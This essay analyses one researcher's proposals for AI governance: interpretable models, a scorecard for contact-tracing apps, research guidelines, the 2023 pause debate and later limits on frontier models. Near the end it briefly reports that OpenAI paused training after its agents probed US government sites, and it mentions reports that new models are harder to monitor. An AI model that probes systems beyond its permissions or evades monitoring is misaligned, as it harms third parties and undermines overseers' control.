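When a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know why. *Interpretable deep-learning models to help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa and Sirmacek, 2021) distinguishes between explainability and interpretability, and the answer depends on that distinction. An explainability method shows which inputs mattered. One common method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one changes it, averaged over different combinations of the others. It might show that the applicant's postcode counted heavily. It would not show how the model got from the postcode to a refusal, which is what Vinuesa and Sirmacek mean by interpretability.

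They recommend a method by the physicist Miles Cranmer and colleagues that turns parts of a neural network into ordinary algebra. It has four steps:

1. Build a network from separate parts, with a structure that suits the data. For a model of planets, one part might calculate the pull between two bodies and another might add up the pulls.
2. Train the network in the usual way.
3. Fit a formula to each part. A genetic algorithm combines pieces of algebra at random, keeps the combinations that best match the part's behaviour, and repeats the process. A preference for simple models helps to keep the formulas short.
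4. Replace the parts with their formulas.

If the formulas fit well, they make nearly the same predictions as the network, and people can read them. Vinuesa and Sirmacek report that in Cranmer's work the formulas did better than the original network on new data. They present the method as a way to interpret already-trained networks, but its first step requires a network with the right structure, so someone with an ordinary trained network may have to start again.

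Their example is the use of satellite images to map poverty. As they describe it, a neural network picked out features such as night-time light, roofing material and distance to urban areas, and predicted how much people consume per day. They sketch what a formula might look like without giving values for its constants. With invented numbers, it could be:

c = 0.60 + 0.50√n + 0.80r − 0.02d

Here c is consumption in dollars per person per day, n is the brightness of lights at night on a scale from 0 to 100, r is the share of houses with metal roofs, and d is the distance to the nearest city in kilometres. For an imaginary village with n = 4, r = 0.25 and d = 30, the formula gives 0.60 + 1.00 + 0.20 − 0.60 = $1.20. If brightness rises from 4 to 9, the prediction goes up by 50 cents, but a rise from 49 to 54 adds only about 17 cents. An explainability method might show that light mattered most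 in the village, but the formula also shows that extra light adds less where the lights are already bright.

The formula does not show what causes poverty. A government that put up street lamps in the village could raise the prediction to $1.70 without making anyone richer, because bright lights are largely a sign that people can afford electricity. The weight it gives each input may also be arbitrary. If r = 0.70 − 0.015d held exactly for every village in the data, so that metal roofs became rarer with distance from the city, the formula c = 1.16 + 0.50√n − 0.032d would make the same predictions without including roofs. To learn whether better roofs or roads reduce poverty, researchers would need an experiment or some other way to separate cause from correlation.

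Vinuesa and Sirmacek hope that interpretable models will clarify the dynamics of poverty and help policymakers design better actions. A formula could suggest what to test and expose a model that relies on something absurd. The chapter by Sirmacek and colleagues describes a US system that predicted the wrong thing. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for patients' medical needs. Because of historic differences in spending, it was less likely to select Black patients for extra care than white patients with similar needs. A readable formula for cost would have had the same fault, although a reader might have noticed it sooner.

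None of this scales easily to large language models. A formula with billions of terms would be as hard to read as the network it replaced. Researchers can identify some patterns of activity inside these models that correspond to concepts, and can trace parts of how a model reaches some answers, but this is far from a readable account of the whole model. The European Commission still says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. According to Uuk, the Commission has also asked developers about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. A law that required interpretability in Vinuesa's 2021 sense would therefore rule out today's leading models. That might be reasonable for loan decisions, where simpler models are available, but as a general rule it would ban most of what people now call AI.

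### A scorecard for contact-tracing apps

Vinuesa made his most concrete proposal for oversight in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when governments were introducing phone apps to warn people who had been near an infected person. *A socio-technical framework for digital contact tracing* (Vinuesa, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) sets out 19 criteria for these apps, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Six concern the effect on citizens, five the technology and eight the governance. For example, an app scores 2 if downloading it is voluntary, 1 if people need it to enter certain places, and 0 if the law makes them use it. It also scores 2 if it has a sunset clause with a clear date and procedure for shutting it down, 1 if these details are vague, and 0 if there is no clause.

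The team applied the criteria to Austria's Stopp Corona, the UK's NHS COVID-19 app and Singaporean app TraceTogether. Only TraceTogether was already in use. All three scored poorly on governance. None met the criteria for a sunset clause, a ban on using the data for other purposes such as placing people at crime scenes, or a right to contest the app's decisions. The team also assessed guidelines in which the European Data Protection Board said that apps should stop once the situation returned to "normal". They wanted an end date instead, because nobody could be sure what normal would mean after the lockdowns.

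This is much more useful than a general call for transparency, because a developer can see what to change. But some of the scores are debatable. An app gets 2 points if the state owns it, 1 if a health agency or research institute does, and 0 if a company does. People who fear government surveillance, a concern raised in the 2020 study's discussion of citizen scores, might prefer the research institute.

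A bigger gap is that no criterion covers whether the app slows the spread of the virus. Vinuesa and colleagues call effectiveness central to the decision. They cite estimates that 60% of the population, or even 80–90%, would have to use an app, at a time when no country seemed to have passed 25%. Yet an app could get full marks for protecting privacy without preventing any infections. Carnovale and Louisy (2021), in *Public Health, Technology, and Human Rights*, judged systems in Ireland, Ecuador, Haiti and the Philippines by four principles: scientific validity, necessity, a time limit and proportionality. The first two fill this gap, because collecting people's data for an app that doesn't work is unjustified, however well its developers protect the data.

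Scores also go out of date, so an assessment made before launch needs repeating. In *Digital Contact Tracing Against COVID-19 in Europe*, Blasimme, Ferretti and Vayena (2021) followed the apps in eight countries and found that both the technology and its governance were still changing during the second wave.

### Guidelines for AI in research

By 2025 Vinuesa was calling for regular reassessment, though in a narrower field. The guidelines in the 2025 paper on scientific discovery concern researchers who use language models, especially to write and review proposals. Vinuesa and colleagues ask for regular audits to detect bias, and for records of the inputs, training data and "decision pathways" behind a model's suggestions. They consider fixed regulation insufficient because the models change so fast, and want adaptive governance with real-time audits, simulations of what might go wrong, and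 regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out systems under supervision. They also want support for open-source models and backup plans for institutions, to avoid dependence on a few companies.

Researchers can follow some of this advice immediately, such as checking every reference a model supplies. But they can't document the training data of a proprietary model if its developer keeps the data secret. Only the developer can disclose it, and guidelines for scientists don't bind developers. Open models would help if they were good enough for the work and their developers released the training data.

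In *Large language models and research progress*, a November 2025 Michigan Engineering interview, Vinuesa suggested that scientists publish their prompts along with their data, so that readers can judge how much of the thinking was human. He opposed listing a language model as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for falsified data, and wanted humans to stay involved in writing and judging proposals. He also called for "true explainability", meaning an understanding of how models do what they do, which is close to what he and Sirmacek had called interpretability in 2021.

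When asked who should write the guidelines, he proposed a global dialogue with significant input from scientists, especially machine-learning researchers, since they know best how their systems work. That would bring in the insight he asked for in 2020. But many of those researchers work for the companies that would have to follow the rules, and he did not say how to keep their expertise separate from their employers' interests.

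### Ethical AI and sustainable AI

Vinuesa and colleagues concede in their 2020 study that AI can serve the goals without being fully ethical. A poverty map made from satellite images, for example, might direct aid to the right villages even though the residents never agreed to be observed. They therefore recommend that projects aimed at the goals state their ethical principles openly and show how these match existing guidelines. This is a modest request, since a project could admit that it ignores consent and still comply.

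The concession also limits what the rest of his programme can achieve. An interpretable, audited and voluntary app may not help meet any target, while a secretive one may help a great deal, so regulators would have to check ethics and sustainability separately. The study gives no rule for choosing between the two when they conflict, but according to it the goals should complement the UN's human rights commitments, not replace them. On that view, a government could not justify violating the villagers' rights by pointing to its progress on poverty.

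## Why he prefers regulation to a pause

On 22 March 2023, just over a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute according to Fortune (2023), signed it. Two months later, Vinuesa and Fuso Nerini, two of his co-authors on the 2020 study, signed a reply arguing against a pause.

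The proposed pause covered only the training of certain AI models. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) wanted every leading developer to stop this training in a way that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories added that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people could keep using systems already on the market, and that only a very small group of developers could train the models covered by the pause. It suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation in a training run.

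### The reply in *Nature Climate Change*

Vinuesa and Fuso Nerini wrote *Halting generative AI advancements may slow down progress in climate research* (2023) with four others. The lead author was Francesca Larosa, a researcher at KTH's Climate Action Centre. Sergio Hoyas and Alberto Conejero work at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), and Javier García-Martínez is a chemist at the University of Alicante. Their argument is roughly this:

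1. Climate change is an emergency.
2. Large language models help researchers to analyse what is known about it.
3. Policymakers may mistake a limited pause for a call to halt AI altogether, which would slow that research.
4. Therefore regulating and validating the models would do more good than halting their development.

In a summary on his website, Conejero writes that the six share some of the signatories' concerns but fear that countries "not aware of the full picture" might stop developing AI entirely. They also object that the letter did not open a debate about what a halt would mean for other sciences.

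His co-authors are blunter in a UPV press release, *Stopping AI research does not help the fight against climate change* (2023). Larosa says regulation and validation "would bring far more benefits to society than stopping their development". García-Martínez calls language technologies "fundamental tools" for studying climate change, and Conejero complains that the institute seems to have overlooked the problem. The release does not quote Vinuesa. The closest thing to a statement of his own is a note from his research group at KTH, *FLOW researchers’ work published in Nature Climate Change* (2023), which recommends "holistic regulation" instead of a pause, emphasizing transparency and interpretability.

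### How much research a pause would have delayed

Climate change is urgent, and *Developing trustworthy AI for climate services at scale*, a 2026 paper, puts warming at around 2.5–3 °C by 2100 on the current path of emissions. But climate change will remain an emergency for decades, so a six-month pause matters only if the tools it held back would have changed what people did. Conejero replies that nobody knows whether there will be a point of no return.

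Neither UPV nor Conejero estimates how much research would have had to wait. Researchers could still have used GPT-4 and weaker models, as well as most of the specialised models that climate scientists use. Microsoft, for example, trained its Aurora model on over a million hours of geophysical data to forecast air quality, waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. According to The Star's *AI is fast-tracking climate research* (2025), Aurora was more accurate than a leading conventional model and Google DeepMind's GraphCast on 91% of the targets that its creators set. Aurora took far less computation to train than GPT-4, so a limit based on computation would not have affected it.

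The reply is about language models, and software that sorts and summarises papers would help climate researchers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses tens of thousands of papers in each cycle, and its last full assessment ran to about 8,000 pages. But researchers already had some software for this. In 2021, Max Callaghan and colleagues used machine learning to map 100,000 studies of climate impacts. The IPCC's current cycle also lasts until 2029 or 2030, so researchers would still have had years to use a model that arrived six months late.

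García-Martínez's phrase "fundamental tools" seems premature for the newest models. Three years later, Ou, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues still describe large general-purpose models, in *Artificial intelligence to support cross-disciplinary climate change research*, as a "new opportunity" to bring together research on climate risks and on how societies respond. *Developing trustworthy AI for climate services at scale* describes generative AI as unproven for giving people climate advice. Hoyas makes the more specific point in the press release that models more powerful than GPT-4 could analyse long documents and find complex links between them. A pause would have delayed these uses.

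Training AI models harms the climate, as the six authors acknowledge. UPV puts the emissions from training GPT-3 at 188 times those of a one-way flight from New York to San Francisco, but it names no study for this figure and does not say whether it means one passenger's share of the flight or the whole aircraft. The total would be about one full airliner's emissions on that route in the first case and 188 airliners' in the second. Either amount is tiny compared with the world's emissions, so it is a poor reason to support or oppose a pause. The figure also leaves out the emissions from using the model.

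### The team's own test

The same six people later tried language models on real policy documents. In *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy*, Larosa, Hoyas and colleagues (2025) began with the climate plans that countries submit every five years under the Paris Agreement. They used two methods to identify which SDGs each paragraph concerned and whether it described an opportunity or a risk for climate action. One method was based on ClimateBERT, a language model with extra training on climate texts, and the other on a general model.

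To choose the general model, they compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with Google's Gemini 1.0. They asked each for the top three goals in a sample of paragraphs by "dominance", "relevance" or "prominence", and ran each version three times with the paragraphs in random order. GPT-3.5's answers changed with the wording. They say they chose Gemini because it was consistent across all runs, which contradicts their report of differences between runs for both models. They needed eight attempts to reach a final prompt, and they checked the results by hand because the field had no benchmark.

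In a second analysis, they looked for synergies, where progress on one goal helps another, and trade-offs, where it does harm. The model first named the goals a text concerned, then judged how each pair affected each other. About 80% of the goals it named matched those experts had assigned in a European Commission database. It missed the partnerships goal too often and found the poverty goal too often. The 80% is promising, but it only measures whether the model could tell what a text was about. Judging whether one goal helps or harms another was harder, and the published prompt for that task mistakenly gives the researchers' example of a trade-off, climate change increasing poverty, as an example of a synergy.

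People therefore had to choose the documents, write and rewrite the prompts, check the answers and work out what they meant for policy. Larosa and colleagues add that policy texts result from negotiation and compromise, so they may not state governments' motives. Much of this work would remain however powerful the model was. The pause would also hardly have affected the study, because ClimateBERT and GPT-3.5 existed before the letter and the authors treat Gemini 1.0 as equal to GPT-3.5.

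The study does support Hoyas on long documents. Many earlier models worked sentence by sentence, while larger ones such as Gemini 1.5 can read a whole report, and the amount of text a model reads at once strongly affects which links it finds. But rapid development also caused problems. Google has withdrawn Gemini 1.0, so nobody can repeat the analysis with the same model, and Larosa and colleagues warn that such withdrawals threaten the reproducibility of research. Current models would probably do better than 80%, though somebody would still have to check them.

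### Could a limited pause become a general halt?

Some confusion was likely, and UPV's press release is an example. Its headline is about "stopping AI research", and García-Martínez and Conejero both argue against stopping it, although the signatories had said they didn't want that. This makes the fear of misunderstanding more believable, but it also means the critics were partly answering a demand nobody had made. If the danger is that policymakers will misread the proposal, explaining it clearly would be a simpler remedy than rejecting it.

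The Future of Life Institute points to a precedent in biology. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because of possible hazards. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they and government experts prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for the rest, and biotechnology later made huge progress. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because those scientists were not companies competing for customers.

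AI companies have now tried pauses themselves. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI paused again in September after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on those sites. Neither pause became a general halt, but a government moratorium might be harder to lift than a pause a company can end whenever it likes. The 2023 signatories had also wanted a pause that others could verify, whereas outsiders had little way to check what OpenAI was doing, and Liu notes that some suspected a marketing ploy.

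Vinuesa and his co-authors would have had a stronger objection if they had focused on the pause's length. Six months was a minimum, and the institute admitted that the new rules and institutions it wanted would take longer. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would not affect today's climate tools but has no end date. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so.

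### When rules arrive late

The signatories wanted both regulation and a pause, which the reply treats as alternatives. They asked for new regulatory authorities, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. They also wanted developers to make existing systems more transparent and interpretable, which is very close to what Vinuesa's group recommended. The two sides disagree about whether companies should keep training more powerful models while governments write the rules.

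The EU moved earlier than most, but its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable more than three years after the letter, and only after the Hugging Face break-in. This delay is a serious problem for anyone who relies on regulation alone. It is also a problem for the letter's signatories, because a six-month pause would have covered only about a seventh of it.

The signatories could also cite the 2020 study's warning that governments cannot keep up with AI, because a pause is one of the few measures that would give governments time to catch up. A defender of the reply could answer that regulators learn about new models mainly by seeing them in use. The defender could also argue that six months is too short to learn much, but that is an argument for a longer pause.

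The risks from AI may be urgent too. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* argues that dangers from AI may materialise sooner than many climate impacts, though it recommends no single response and stresses how uncertain such forecasts are. If the argument is even roughly right, the climate emergency alone is not enough to decide between regulation and a pause, because delaying AI safety could do as much harm as delaying climate research.

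Some people now want a much longer pause, including Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, and that the United States couldn't slow down for that long without such a deal. This would set back climate research far more than the pause proposed in 2023, so the objection about lost benefits is much stronger here. Whether the longer pause is still justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the reply's case about climate research doesn't address.

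A pause is also politically difficult, but this is only a weak reason to prefer strict regulation, which would face the same resistance. According to Condon, President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Limits that depend on safeguards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up, an approach between a halt and ordinary regulation. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

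OpenAI proposed a more definite mechanism on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Development would stop only at a limit, and only until the safeguards were in place. Climate researchers could keep using every model below that limit.

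OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a common measure of how well models predict text. If a model always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a lower score means better predictions. Scores are easy to compare, but they do not directly measure what a model can do with tools or whether people can control it. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the actual danger.

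The proposal lacks most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the AI industry police itself, since companies competing for customers and investors have strong reasons to keep going. A legislature could fill these gaps by setting the first limit, empowering an independent body to inspect the evidence, and penalising companies that exceeded the limit. Such a law would be a form of regulation, and it would also stop a company from training a more powerful model until it could show that the model was safe.
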